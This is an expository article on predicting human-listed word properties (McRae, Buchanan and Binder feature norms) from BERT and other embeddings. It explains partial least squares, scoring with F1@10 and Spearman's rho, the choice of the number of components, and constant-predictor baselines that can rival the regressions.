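# Predicting human-listed word properties from language-model embeddings, and why random or shuffled properties can also score

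## How properties are predicted from embeddings, and what a good score is taken to show

Property inference is a technique for studying word embeddings, the vectors that language models use to represent words. A researcher takes words whose properties people have listed (a raven is a bird, a cucumber is green), fits a regression that predicts those properties from the embeddings, and tests it on words left out of the fitting. Computational linguists have used the technique since about 2015 to study what kinds of meaning a model learns from text alone, and many have taken a good score as evidence that the embeddings encode the properties. Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues dispute this interpretation in *Prediction is not Explanation* (2025), partly because random properties also earn a score.

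### Embeddings

Words with similar meanings tend to appear near the same other words, and embeddings are built from this pattern. The oldest method counts how often a word occurs near each of many other words. *From distributional semantics to feature norms* (Făgărășan, Vecchi and Clark, 2015) shows part of the row of counts for *cat*: 4,516 co-occurrences with *dog*, 3,124 with *black*, 2,480 with *animal* and 1,500 with *book*. This row is a vector, and each of its columns is labelled with a word. Later methods compress the counts, or train a neural network to predict a word's neighbours and use the network's internal numbers as the vector. The resulting vectors have only a few hundred dimensions and work better in most applications, but their columns have no labels. There is no column for "is green", because any information about colour is spread over many columns that also encode other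 things. Property inference is an attempt to recover readable labels from these vectors.

Much of this literature relies on BERT, Google's 2018 language model, which computes a separate vector for each occurrence of a word at each of its layers. Researchers who want a single vector per word either average over many sentences or use the input layer, where the vector does not yet reflect the surrounding words. In the base version of BERT, that vector has 768 numbers.

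### Feature norms

The properties come from psychology studies. For the best-known collection, which Ken McRae and colleagues published in 2005, students at three universities received forms listing concepts, with ten blank lines for each. The instructions asked for different kinds of property, such as how a thing looks or feels, what people use it for, and what category it belongs to. *Domain Embeddings for Generating Complex Descriptions of Concepts in Italian Language* (2024) reproduces the entry for *duck*, which includes "is a bird", "is an animal", "waddles", "lays eggs" and "hunted by people".

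Thirty people listed properties for each concept. McRae's group merged answers that differed only in wording, dropped those that fewer than five people gave, and recorded how many people gave each remaining one. For *cucumber*, 25 of the 30 wrote that it is a vegetable, 24 that people eat it in salads, 23 that it is green and 15 that it is long; 12 mentioned pickles, 9 skin and 7 gardens. The entry for *raven* includes three category labels, bird, animal and scavenger. Psychologists call such a dataset feature norms.

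These lists record only the properties that came to mind, so they leave out many true ones. Făgărășan and colleagues point out that *cat* has no entry for "has teeth". Rosenfeld and Erk, in *An analysis of property inference methods* (2022), give the example of *tiger*, which has no entry for "has a tail", although *squirrel* and *zebra* do. A blank in the norms may therefore mean that the property is false, or only that too few people mentioned it. The usual scores count a predicted property as an error if it is missing from the norms. Derby, Miller and Devereux, who proposed a prediction method in *Feature2Vec* (2019), warn that such a prediction is not necessarily wrong.

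Herasimchyk and colleagues work with three datasets, and most of the later argument depends on how differently these are built.

| Dataset | Concepts | Features | What a cell holds | Cells above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 541 | 2,526 | number of people, out of 30, who listed the feature | 7,259 (0.5%) |
| Buchanan | 4,436 | 3,981 | share of respondents who gave the feature | 69,238 (0.4%) |
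| Binder | 534 | 62 | average rating between 0 and 6 | 33,108 (100%) |

The McRae norms cover only concrete nouns, which have between 6 and 26 features each and 13.4 on average. The 2019 norms from Erin Buchanan and colleagues also cover other parts of speech. About 70% of their concepts are nouns, the rest are mostly adjectives and verbs, and the average concept has 15.6 features. Buchanan and colleagues also split the answers into single words. In *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*, Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023) give the example of "found in kitchens", which becomes two features, "found" and "kitchen".

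In 2016, Jeffrey Binder and colleagues instead fixed 65 features in advance and had online workers rate each word on them. They chose aspects of experience that neuroscience ties to particular brain systems, such as vision, taste, pain, speech and fear. *Dog* averages 5.35 for vision and 0.35 for cognition, while *love* averages 0.79 for vision and 4.52 for cognition. Three of the features lack ratings for some words, since it is hard to rate how far an adjective is "caused" by something. Herasimchyk and colleagues drop those three features and one duplicated word, leaving 534 words and 62 features.

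Open lists almost inevitably produce sparse tables. The McRae table has 541 rows and 2,526 columns, or nearly 1.4 million cells, and people filled about one in 190 of them. (Buchanan's may be even sparser than the table above suggests, because Herasimchyk and colleagues count 3,981 unique features but report using a matrix with 11,443 columns.) Binder's table has no empty cells, because the raters had to answer every question. Its low numbers are therefore judgements, such as the 0.79 that *love* scores on vision, whereas a zero in the McRae table usually means only that people didn't mention the property.

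### Fitting and scoring

The procedure uses two matrices, X for the embeddings and Y for the norms, each with one row per concept in the same order. With BERT and the McRae norms, X is 541 × 768 and Y is 541 × 2,526. Researchers fit a function that takes a row of X and approximates the matching row of Y. If the function is linear, each predicted feature value is a weighted sum of the 768 embedding values, so 768 × 2,526 weights, close to two million, must be estimated from 541 examples. Most researchers therefore use partial least squares, a regression that predicts the features through a small number of intermediate dimensions, or a neural network with one small hidden layer.

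Researchers test whether f generalizes by fitting it on some concepts and predicting the features of others. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the concepts into ten parts, fit f on nine of them (about 487 McRae concepts), predict the features of the remaining 54 or so, and repeat until they have predicted every part. Each concept then has one prediction, from a regression fitted without that concept's features. Some studies instead hold out a single word at a time.

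When the word *raven* is held out, the regression predicts 2,526 property values for it, hardly any of them exactly zero. Scoring compares these values with the real ones, and the method differs between sparse and dense norms.

For McRae and Buchanan, Herasimchyk and colleagues use F1@10. They take the ten features with the highest predicted values and count how many of them people had in fact listed. Precision is the number of hits divided by ten; recall is the number of hits divided by the number of listed features. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to

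F1@10 = 2 × hits / (10 + number listed).

If a concept has 13 listed features and three of them appear in the predicted top ten, precision is 0.30, recall is 3/13, or 0.23, and F1@10 is 6/23, or about 0.26. The highest possible score for this concept is 20/23, or 0.87, when all ten predictions are correct. The counts in the norms don't affect the score, so "is a vegetable", with 25 votes, counts as much as "grows in gardens", with 7.

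A top ten makes little sense for Binder's ratings, where every feature applies to some degree. The usual score is Spearman's ρ, a correlation between rankings. For one word, sort its features by the human ratings, sort them again by the predicted ratings, and compare positions. If d is the difference between a feature's two positions and m the number of features, then, without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1)).

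People rank four of the features of *dog* in the order vision (5.35), pleasant (3.94), benefit (3.58) and cognition (0.35). If a prediction swaps pleasant and benefit and leaves the others in place, the squared rank differences sum to 2, and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Averaging ρ over all words gives a per-concept score.

One can also go down a column of the table. A per-feature score takes a single feature, vision for instance, and asks whether the words that people rated high on it also have high predictions. Spearman's ρ works in this direction too, and so does R², the share of variance explained:

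R² = 1 − Σ(rating − prediction)² / Σ(rating − mean rating)²,

with both sums running over the words. A prediction that always equals the mean rating gets 0, a perfect one gets 1, and on held-out words the value can be negative, when the predictions are worse than the mean. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) scores this way: a linear regression, ten-fold cross-validation over 2,859 words, and a separate R² and ρ for each of eleven sensorimotor dimensions.

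Papers report both the per-concept and per-feature scores as an average ρ, so the two are easy to confuse. The per-concept score measures how well a prediction ranks the features of a single word, such as vision above cognition for *dog*. Only the per-feature score measures how well it ranks different words on the same feature, such as *dog* above *love* for vision.

### How the method became a test of embeddings

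The idea began as a theory of how people learn words. In 2012 the psychologists Brendan Johns and Michael Jones modelled a reader who meets an unfamiliar word and infers its properties from familiar words that occur in similar contexts. In their formula, the predicted strength of a property is the sum of its strengths for the familiar words, each weighted by the similarity of that word's vector to the new word's. Rosenfeld and Erk give an example in which *dog* is new while *cat* and *truck* are known. *Dog* occurs in contexts much more like those of *cat* than those of *truck*, so the method predicts that a dog is a pet with claws, but also, wrongly, that it meows.

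In 2015, Făgărășan and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with partial least squares. Norms are expensive to collect, and they wanted a mapping that could supply them for any word with an embedding. They fitted the mapping on 400 McRae concepts and tested it on 138. The true feature vector was among the twenty nearest neighbours of the predicted one for up to half of the test concepts, compared with 3.7% by chance, but it was the nearest neighbour for fewer than 4%. Their best mean average precision, a score that rises as listed features move towards the top of the predicted ranking, was 0.37. About 19% of the features never occurred in the training concepts, so no regression could have ranked them well.

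The examples given by Făgărășan and colleagues show the quality of the predictions better than the averages do. For *gun*, the top features were "used for killing", "a weapon", "made of metal" and "is dangerous". The prediction for *jar* was close to *bucket* and *strainer*, and they judged the mapping too coarse to capture the fact that a jar usually has a lid. For *love*, which is far from any concrete noun in the training data, the top features were "an animal", "made of metal" and "is sharp". They concluded only that feature-based representations generalise to new concepts, and that the mapping may help to explain how the use of a word relates to human experience of the thing it names.

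In the same year, Rubinstein, Levi and colleagues (2015) used prediction scores to measure what embeddings represent, rather than to obtain the properties themselves. In *How Well Do Distributional Models Capture Different Types of Semantic Knowledge?*, they compared how well a model predicts categories ("is an animal") and attributes ("is green"), and concluded that the extent to which embeddings represent knowledge depends heavily on its type.

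Rosenfeld and Erk later found that previous studies had each used their own method and data, and ran the first systematic comparison, on McRae and three other property datasets. Label propagation did best on the two sets of feature norms. In this method, a word takes on the properties of its nearest neighbours, and the process repeats until the values settle. Johns and Jones's weighted sum, the oldest of the methods, consistently beat ordinary linear partial least squares. Rosenfeld and Erk say the main purpose of such work is to better understand the information that word vectors contain.

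In *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features*, Chersoni, Santus and colleagues (2021) applied an approach from neuroscience, where researchers map brain scans onto semantic features and, if the mapping succeeds, infer that the brain encodes those features. They mapped ten kinds of embedding onto Binder's ratings, one held-out word at a time. BERT reached an average ρ of 0.82 per word and 0.77 per feature, and an older model that builds its vectors from grammatical relations did equally well. Predictions were best for features related to thought, cause and social life, and weaker for space and time. Chersoni and colleagues presented these differences as showing "which semantic features are best encoded in word embeddings", and attributed the weaker predictions to the lack of first-hand experience of the world in text.

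They wrote that success on probing tasks, a closely related method that trains a classifier on embeddings to detect one linguistic property, gives only indirect evidence of what a vector contains. They offered the mapping onto readable features as a way to see what is in the vector. But the mapping is also a trained predictor with a score, so the same doubt applies to it.

Chronis and colleagues relied less on the score alone. They mapped BERT embeddings to all three norm datasets and found the fit about as good as for older embeddings. They then tested whether the predicted features separate the senses of an ambiguous word, a distinction the regression had not learned from the norms. Finally, they used the features to study grammar, and found that the same noun is more agent-like as the subject of a sentence than as the object. These tests provide additional evidence, so an objection to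 the basic score does not automatically apply to them.

The method is still in regular use. The software package *semantic-features* (2025) trains networks to map embeddings from BERT and two related models to the word properties in the same three datasets. *Where meaning lives* (2026) probes encoder and decoder language models for 58 word features, such as concreteness and the age at which people learn a word, over nearly 10,000 words.

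### The inference in dispute

Few of these studies spell out the argument from score to meaning. Written out, it runs roughly as follows.

1. A regression predicts the features of held-out concepts much better than a random baseline does.
2. All the regression receives about a held-out concept is its embedding.
3. So the embedding supplies the information on which the good predictions rest.
4. Therefore the embedding encodes those features.

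The main strength of cross-validation is that it tests the regression on concepts whose properties it never saw in training, so memorising the answers cannot explain its success. But the embedding may not supply all the information behind a good score. The regression also learns general facts about the norms, such as that some features are common, and part of any score may come from these. Even when the information does come from the embedding, it may not be specific to the property being predicted. If the embedding of *raven* places it among the birds but holds nothing specific about feathers, the regression will still predict feathers because the other birds have them. The embedding then encodes "has feathers" in the sense that the feature can be recovered from the vector, but claims about which properties a model has picked up usually mean more than that.

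Researchers also commonly compare scores across kinds of features or sets of norms, and take a higher score to mean that the embedding encodes those features better. This inference requires the further assumption that only the embedding's content makes some features easier to predict than others.

Herasimchyk and colleagues began their critique by reproducing the standard result. They took word vectors from the input layer of BERT base, averaging the pieces where BERT splits a word into several, and ran ten-fold cross-validation. They followed the earlier studies' procedure more closely than their choice of vectors, since Chersoni and colleagues had averaged the output of a larger BERT over 1,000 sentences per word. Partial least squares scored an F1@10 of 0.25 on McRae and 0.18 on Buchanan, and a ρ of 0.74 on Binder. A small neural network came within 0.03 of each figure. When random numbers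 replaced the norms, partial least squares scored 0.01 on all three. An F1@10 of 0.25 corresponds to about three correct features in the top ten for a McRae concept of average length, and 0.18 to a little over two for a Buchanan concept. The Binder score is a rank correlation, which can't be converted into a number of correct features, so the higher figure alone doesn't show that BERT captures Binder's features better than McRae's.

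## How the regression works and why its size matters

Partial least squares, the regression behind most of these scores, reduces each word's embedding to k intermediate dimensions and predicts every property from those. Herasimchyk and colleagues use k = 25 for McRae, 80 for Buchanan and 20 for Binder. All 2,526 McRae features of a word are therefore predicted from just 25 numbers.

### Partial least squares step by step

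Let x̄ be the average embedding of the training concepts and ȳ their average feature vector. The regression first centres the data by subtracting x̄ from every row of X and ȳ from every row of Y. It then performs the following steps k times.

1. Find a direction u in embedding space and a direction v in feature space, both of length 1, that make Cov(Xu, Yv) as large as possible. These are the leading singular vectors of XᵀY, the matrix that relates every embedding dimension to every feature.
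2. Compute t = Xu, which gives each concept one number, its position along u.
3. Regress both matrices on t, which gives p = Xᵀt / (tᵀt) and q = Yᵀt / (tᵀt).
4. Subtract what t explains, replacing X with X − tpᵀ and Y with Y − tqᵀ.

After k rounds, collect the vectors u, p and q as the columns of matrices U, P and Q. The prediction for a new word with embedding x is

ŷ = ȳ + (x − x̄)M, where M = U(PᵀU)⁻¹Qᵀ.

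In a made-up example with two embedding dimensions, *cat* and *dog* have the value 2 on the first dimension, and *truck* and *bus* have 0. On the second dimension, *cat* and *truck* have 1, and *dog* and *bus* have 3. Twenty people listed "is an animal" for each animal, and twenty listed "has wheels" for each vehicle. After centring, only the first dimension covaries with the features, so u points along it, and one round explains both features completely. For a new word with 0.5 on the first dimension, the regression predicts 5 votes for "is an animal" and 15 for "has wheels". For a word with the average embedding, it predicts 10 votes for each feature.

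Centring thus makes the average feature vector, ȳ, the default prediction for every word, and the regression uses the embedding only to adjust that prediction.

Herasimchyk and colleagues use the implementation in the Python library scikit-learn. According to the library's *Cross decomposition* guide, the number of components, k, controls the strength of regularisation, meaning how tightly the method restricts the fit. By default, the software divides each column by its standard deviation, so a feature that only one training concept has carries as much weight in the search for v as one that a hundred concepts have. This could matter for McRae, where 67% of the features occur with a single concept.

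### Reduced-rank regression and small networks

The matrix M has rank at most k because it is built from matrices with only k columns. Reduced-rank regression imposes the same limit directly by choosing the M that minimises the total squared error ‖XM − Y‖² on the centred data, subject to rank(M) ≤ k. Rudkiewicz and Verbockhaven (2026), in *On Reduced Rank Regression*, show that this is the same problem as fitting a product M = AB, where A has k columns and B has k rows. A compresses the embedding into k numbers, and B expands these into feature values. With k = 25, the two matrices contain about 82,000 weights, compared with 1.9 million for an unrestricted M.

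Partial least squares also produces an M of rank k, but usually a different one. The covariance in step 1 equals the correlation between Xu and Yv multiplied by their standard deviations. Partial least squares therefore favours directions along which the embeddings vary widely, whereas reduced-rank regression only minimises the error.

Herasimchyk and colleagues use a neural network with one hidden layer of k units. It computes h = tanh(xA + a) and ŷ = hB + b, where a and b are vectors of constants. Without the tanh, the network computes xAB plus a constant, where xAB is a linear map of rank at most k. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) calls this kind of linear network a "reduced rank regression model". If training reaches the lowest possible squared error, the linear network gives the same fit as reduced-rank regression. The real network is close to linear when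 the inputs to its hidden units are small, since tanh(0.2) is 0.197, but not when they are large.

In practice the two methods perform similarly. Their scores are within 0.03 of each other, and their mean squared errors on held-out concepts are almost the same for two of the datasets. On McRae the error is 0.67 for partial least squares and 0.68 for the network, and on Buchanan it is 2.60 for both. On Binder the network's error is about 15% higher (0.99 against 0.86), so "equivalent" is a little strong for that dataset.

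Herasimchyk and colleagues say that earlier studies found larger differences mainly because they set k too high. This doesn't fully explain the largest gap that Chronis and colleagues reported, an error on Binder of 2.37 for partial least squares and 0.88 for a network. Chronis and colleagues tried k = 50, 100 and 300, and at k = 50 Herasimchyk and colleagues measured an error of only 0.88 for partial least squares. A much larger k could explain the gap, but Chronis and colleagues chose their settings by performance on separate development data, which should have ruled out a bad setting. They also used different vectors, averaged from BERT's eighth layer, so the cause remains unclear.

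The bottleneck also affects how to interpret the score for a single property. With k = 25, every predicted feature vector is the average plus a mixture of the same 25 patterns. If "has feathers" and "lays eggs" have similar weights in those patterns, their predictions rise and fall together. The regression can't learn a separate detector for each of the 2,526 properties, so it predicts a property largely through what that property shares with others. An embedding could also encode a property clearly along a direction that the 25 dimensions leave out, in which case the property would score poorly even though the embedding contains the information.

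### Why a good training score proves nothing

Fitting a single McRae feature, such as "is green", without a rank limit means solving about 487 equations, one per training concept, for 768 weights. If the embeddings are linearly independent, exact solutions exist for any target values, whether they are the real counts, another feature's counts, or random numbers. The main exception in McRae is a handful of ambiguous words. *Hose*, for example, has separate entries for the garden tool and the leggings, but Herasimchyk and colleagues give both the same embedding, so no function of the embedding can fit both entries when their values differ.

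One extreme case in Rudkiewicz and Verbockhaven's experiments had ten examples, 1,000 input dimensions and noisy outputs. The training error was about 10⁻²⁶, which is just rounding error. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) cites an earlier finding that researchers could also train large neural networks to fit their data exactly, even after replacing the labels with random ones.

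A rank limit of 25 prevents an exact fit, but it doesn't make the training error more informative. One of Rudkiewicz and Verbockhaven's solutions for reduced-rank regression starts with the ordinary least-squares fit and keeps the k directions in feature space along which the fitted values vary most. When there are more embedding dimensions than concepts, the least-squares fit generally reproduces Y exactly. Keeping k directions then gives the best rank-k approximation of Y, which doesn't depend on the embeddings, so random vectors would give the same training error as BERT's.

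Partial least squares doesn't fit the data as closely as ordinary least squares when k is small, because its directions depend on how the embeddings vary. *A unified framework for the study of the PLS estimator's properties* (2014) notes that the two methods are identical once k reaches the rank of X.

Binder has a similar number of equations, with about 480 training words. Buchanan has nearly 4,000 training concepts for the same 768 dimensions, so a linear map can't fit arbitrary labels there.

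A near-perfect training fit doesn't show that a regression will fail on new words, either. Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022) prove in *Memorize to Generalize* that when a linear regression has more dimensions than examples and the labels contain very little noise, the best possible predictions on new data require fitting the training data almost exactly. Counts from thirty people per concept are probably too noisy for this result to apply directly. Still, only testing on the held-out concepts can show whether a given regression has overfit.

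### What happens as k grows

For a single target, partial least squares with m components minimises the training error within a search space that grows with m. According to *Optimal spectral shrinkage via Krylov approximation* (Lu, Goodhill and Hu, 2026), the error on new data therefore first falls as components are added, then rises towards that of ordinary least squares.

One reason a regression overfits is that the training words barely differ along some directions of embedding space. Fitting the labels along such a direction requires very large weights, so the prediction for a new word that lies further out along it is badly wrong. *Memorizing without overfitting* (2020) traces overfitting in linear regression to these poorly sampled directions.

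The number of useful components depends on the target. In *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) predict ratings of how pleasant words are from word embeddings. Two components explain about 60% of the variance on held-out words, and adding more hardly raises that share. Yet their significance tests detect signal in the third and fourth components. They warn that later components can improve prediction without corresponding to separate underlying causes, so a best k of 25 doesn't mean that the embedding holds 25 kinds of meaning.

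Herasimchyk and colleagues measured the effect of k on all three datasets. These are their results for partial least squares, averaged over ten folds:

| Norms | k | Training score | Test score | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae (F1@10) | 25 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| McRae (F1@10) | 300 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| Buchanan (F1@10) | 80 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 2.44 | 2.60 |
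| Buchanan (F1@10) | 300 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 2.22 | 2.68 |
| Binder (ρ) | 20 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Binder (ρ) | 50 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.88 |

The errors are mean squared errors in each dataset's own units, so they can't be compared across datasets.

On McRae, increasing k from 25 to 300 raises training F1 from 0.33 to 0.79, close to the maximum of about 0.85 for a concept of average length. But on held-out concepts, F1 falls from 0.25 to 0.24 and the squared error rises by nearly 40%. Buchanan has far more training concepts, and its training F1 reaches only 0.37 at k = 300, as expected when the regression can no longer fit everything.

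### Choosing k by one measure and reporting another

F1 can stay flat while the error rises this much because the squared error includes all 2,526 predicted values for a concept, while F1@10 depends only on which ten are highest. The error on McRae rises by 0.26. Adding an extra error of half a vote in a random direction to every cell would raise the squared error by 0.25. Yet any two features whose predictions were more than one vote apart would keep their order, so the top ten might hardly change.

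On Buchanan, going from k = 80 to k = 300 increases the squared error by about 3% but improves test F1 from 0.18 to 0.21. This may be because the extra dimensions help separate less common features while also adding small errors across thousands of cells that should be zero.

Herasimchyk and colleagues choose k by squared error, which they regard as the more direct indicator of overfitting. They say that F1 can remain stable while a model overfits. That describes McRae well, but F1 on held-out concepts improves for Buchanan, so the model is not overfitting there by that measure. They also call squared error unsuitable for judging whether a method has predicted the right properties, since a prediction can rank the properties correctly and still have a large error. Choosing k by F1 on a separate set of concepts would make more sense if the aim is to find out which properties the method can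 recover.

Chronis and colleagues used 80% of the concepts for training, 10% for choosing the settings and 10% for testing. Herasimchyk and colleagues instead chose the k with the lowest error on the test folds and reported F1 on those same folds. This can inflate the F1, though probably not by much here, because they tuned only one number and the F1 for McRae is almost the same at k = 25 and k = 300.

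They are therefore right that earlier studies set k too high for squared error, typically between 50 and 300, but this has little effect on the published rankings. In their own results, a large k lowers the score by 0.01 on McRae and 0.02 on Binder, and raises it on Buchanan. A large k could matter more for studies that use the predicted values themselves. For instance, Chronis and colleagues compare the senses of a word by the cosine similarity of its predicted feature vectors, and errors spread over thousands of small values can change that similarity without changing the top ten.

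The choice of k matters most when researchers compare datasets. With the same embeddings and norms, the McRae score is 0.07 higher than the Buchanan score at the chosen settings but only 0.03 higher at k = 300. Changing k also changes the ceiling for these comparisons, which is the self-mapping score, the score the method gets when the norms themselves are the input.

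## How much a prediction scores when it ignores the word

Partial least squares starts by predicting the average feature vector ȳ for every word. A constant predictor like this can score well without using the embedding. If a regression barely outscores a constant predictor, its score is weak evidence about the embedding.

### Splitting the feature matrix

Let ȳⱼ be the average value of feature j over all concepts. Every cell of the feature matrix is then a sum of two terms,

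Yᵢⱼ = ȳⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

where eᵢⱼ is the amount by which concept i departs from the average on feature j. A constant predictor can get the averages exactly right, but it has no access to the departures, which contain everything that distinguishes one concept from another.

Suppose that people rate three concepts on five features, A to E:

| | A | B | C | D | E | ρ of the fixed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
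| Concept 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Concept 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Concept 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average | 4.67 | 4.00 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.9 |

The averages rank the features in the order A, B, C, D, E, and this ranking is used as the prediction for all three concepts. It matches concept 1 exactly, so ρ is 1. For concept 2 it reverses two neighbouring pairs, so the squared rank differences sum to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. For concept 3 it reverses one pair, and ρ is 0.9. The mean of 0.9 is higher than the 0.82 that Chersoni and colleagues obtained from BERT on Binder's ratings, even though the prediction is the same for every concept. On A, it is 4.67 for all three, although people rated concept 2 lower than the other two.

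Predicting the same ratings for every word scores so well here because different concepts get similar ratings on the same feature. Differences between the feature averages account for about 91% of the variation around the overall mean rating of 2.6, and individual concepts' departures from those averages account for only 9%.

Let r be the average ρ between the ratings of two different concepts. With n concepts, ranking the features by their average rank gives a per-concept score of roughly √((1 + (n − 1)r)/n), which approaches √r as n grows. In the example, r is 0.77 and the formula gives 0.92, close to the actual 0.9. With many concepts, a constant predictor scores about 0.6 even if r is only 0.36.

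A constant predictor, which gives every word the same ratings, would match the 0.74 that Herasimchyk and colleagues report on Binder if two words' ratings correlated at about 0.55 on average. The actual correlation may well be lower, since people rank vision above cognition for *dog* but the reverse for *love*. The paper reports no constant predictor, and its Rand baseline can't replace one. Rand fills the matrix with random numbers, which gives every feature nearly the same average, so there is no common ranking to learn. The gap between 0.74 and Rand's 0.01 therefore includes any contribution from the feature averages as well as the embedding's.

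### Per-concept and per-feature scores

The constant predictor scores very differently per feature, because it predicts the same value for every concept in a given column of the table. It doesn't rank the concepts, so its ρ is undefined. Its R² is 0.

When researchers cross-validate by holding out one word at a time, the average they predict for each word leaves out that word's own rating. On feature A, concept 2 is rated 4 and concepts 1 and 3 are rated 5, so the prediction is 5 for concept 2 and 4.5 for the other two. The concept with the lowest rating gets the highest prediction. This happens for every feature, so the constant predictor's per-feature ρ is −1. With ten folds the effect is weaker, but it still pushes the score below zero.

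The feature averages therefore can't explain the per-feature ρ of 0.77 that Chersoni and colleagues reached, so the embeddings must have supplied information about individual words. That information doesn't have to be specific to vision or taste, since telling concrete words from abstract ones is enough to rank *dog* above *love* on vision. Their per-concept score is higher, but it is weaker evidence because an unknown part of it comes from the averages.

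### Always naming the ten commonest features

For sparse norms such as McRae's, the natural constant predictor always returns the ten features that occur with the most training concepts. Each correct feature adds about 2/23.4, or 0.085, to the F1@10 of a McRae concept with an average number of features. It adds 0.125 for concepts with the fewest features and 0.056 for those with the most.

The total number of hits over all 541 concepts is the sum of the ten features' frequencies, where a feature's frequency is the number of concepts that have it. If f is the mean of those ten frequencies and every concept has the average number of features, then

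F1@10 ≈ 2 × 10f / (541 × 23.4) ≈ f / 633.

Ten features that each occur with 50 concepts would score 0.08, and ten that each occur with 100 would score 0.16. To match BERT's 0.25, the ten features would have to occur with an average of 158 concepts each. Ten of the 2,526 features would then fill more than a fifth of all the non-empty cells.

This seems unlikely, since McRae's group noted that people tend to list what distinguishes a thing from others, and that few features apply to many concepts. Herasimchyk and colleagues' counts are consistent with this, though the frequencies are also very uneven. The two thirds of features that occur with only one concept fill less than a quarter of the non-empty cells. The most common fifth, about 500 features, fill over two thirds of them and occur with about ten concepts each on average. The top ten must be more frequent than that, but we can't tell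 by how much from the averages.

Rosenfeld and Erk tested a predictor of this kind directly, although with a different measure and with embeddings based on word counts. Their "property frequency" baseline gives each property a value equal to the number of training words that have it, whatever the test word is. They scored it by mean average precision (MAP) and by Spearman's ρ, both per concept:

| Properties | MAP, frequency | MAP, linear PLS | ρ, frequency | ρ, linear PLS |
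|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.108 | 0.317 | 0.049 | 0.077 |
| Vinson–Vigliocco (objects, events and actions) | 0.174 | 0.312 | 0.128 | 0.177 |
| General Inquirer (social and sentiment categories) | 0.215 | 0.495 | 0.161 | 0.222 |
| WordNet (categories from a taxonomy) | 0.303 | 0.442 | 0.063 | 0.067 |

On McRae, the frequency baseline gets about a third of the regression's MAP. If F1@10 fell in the same proportion, predicting the ten most common features for every concept would score about 0.085, or one correct feature per concept compared with BERT's three. This estimate is rough because MAP also depends on the order of the predictions and on features outside the top ten, but it suggests that most of BERT's McRae score doesn't come from feature frequency.

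A second baseline sums a property's values over the training words instead of counting the words. This sum is the average ȳ multiplied by the number of training words, so it ranks properties exactly as partial least squares would if the embedding made no adjustment. Its MAP on McRae is 0.101, so the embeddings account for the rise from there to 0.317.

For the WordNet properties, ranking by frequency alone achieves more than two thirds of the regression's MAP. These properties include very broad categories, such as "entity" and "physical entity", that apply to a large share of nouns. A predictor that always ranks them first will often be right without using any information about the noun. The raw MAP of linear partial least squares is higher for WordNet than for McRae, but its lead over the frequency baseline is smaller (0.14 against 0.21), so the higher raw score doesn't show that the embeddings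 encode WordNet's categories better than McRae's properties.

All ρ values for McRae are low because the measure includes the properties that people didn't list, which all tie at zero, while a regression gives nearly every property a different value. If a share p of the properties is non-zero, the highest possible ρ for a predictor without ties is about √(3p(1 − p)). With 13.4 properties out of 2,526, this comes to 0.13, so the frequency baseline's 0.049 and the regression's 0.077 are sizeable fractions of the maximum.

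### A constant predictor that beat the regression

One way to avoid these ties is to score only the features that people listed for a concept. In one comparison that scored the McRae concepts this way, a constant predictor, which gives every concept the same values, did much better than a regression.

In *Building a shared world*, Herbelot and Vecchi (2015) wanted to predict how many members of a category have a property. For example, all horses are mammals, most have four legs, some are brown and none are scaly. Three people had labelled each listed McRae feature with one of five quantifiers, which Herbelot and Vecchi converted to numbers: no = 0, few = 0.05, some = 0.35, most = 0.95 and all = 1. For *tricycle*, "has 3 wheels" is labelled "all", "used by children" is "most", and "used for transportation" is "few". Features missing from a concept's McRae entry were given a value of 0 for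 that concept.

They also used a smaller dataset of 72 animals and 54 features, in which every animal has a label for every feature. They fitted partial least squares from word vectors to these numbers, training on 400 McRae concepts or 60 animals and testing on the rest. They scored the predictions with Spearman's ρ and left out unlabelled concept–feature pairs, so that the method wouldn't lose points for predicting true features that nobody had listed.

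The next year, Dernoncourt (2016) repeated the experiment with several baselines in *Mapping distributional to model-theoretic semantic spaces*. The simplest predicts each feature's most common value in the training data, again counting only labelled pairs. If most concepts with the feature "is edible" have the label "all", it predicts "all" for every concept. Another baseline replaces the 300-dimensional word vectors with vectors of random numbers, and another copies the values of the most similar training concept. Dernoncourt averaged each method's results over 1,000 random splits into training and test concepts, keeping the training sets the same size as before.

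| Predictor | McRae (ρ) | Animals (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common value of each feature | 0.522 | 0.554 |
| Partial least squares, word vectors | 0.332 | 0.572 |
| Partial least squares, random vectors | 0.087 | 0.419 |
| Nearest neighbour, word vectors | 0.215 | 0.524 |
| Nearest neighbour, random vectors | 0.029 | 0.400 |
| Herbelot and Vecchi's original result | 0.346 | 0.634 |

On McRae, the constant predictor scored 51% higher than Herbelot and Vecchi's regression. A lucky choice of test words can't explain this, because the constant predictor scored higher on its worst split (0.420) than the regression did on its best (0.407). Herbelot and Vecchi report that their three annotators correlated with each other at 0.63 on average, so the constant predictor, which ignores the word, came fairly close to human agreement.

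The animal results vary much more between splits. With only about a dozen test animals, the regression scored from 0.435 to 0.713, so the original 0.634 may partly reflect a favourable split. On average, the regression beat the constant predictor by 0.018.

Dernoncourt also tried to improve the word vectors by moving words closer together when a dictionary or thesaurus links them. The best version raised the regression's score to 0.604 on the animals and 0.344 on McRae. The gain on McRae was 0.012, much smaller than the constant predictor's lead of 0.19.

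### Why the two datasets behave differently

Dernoncourt attributes this to sparse data. Each of the 54 animal features has a label for every animal, so the regression has 60 training examples per feature. The McRae version has 6,187 labelled pairs for 2,201 features, an average of fewer than three concepts per feature, which is very little to learn a mapping from.

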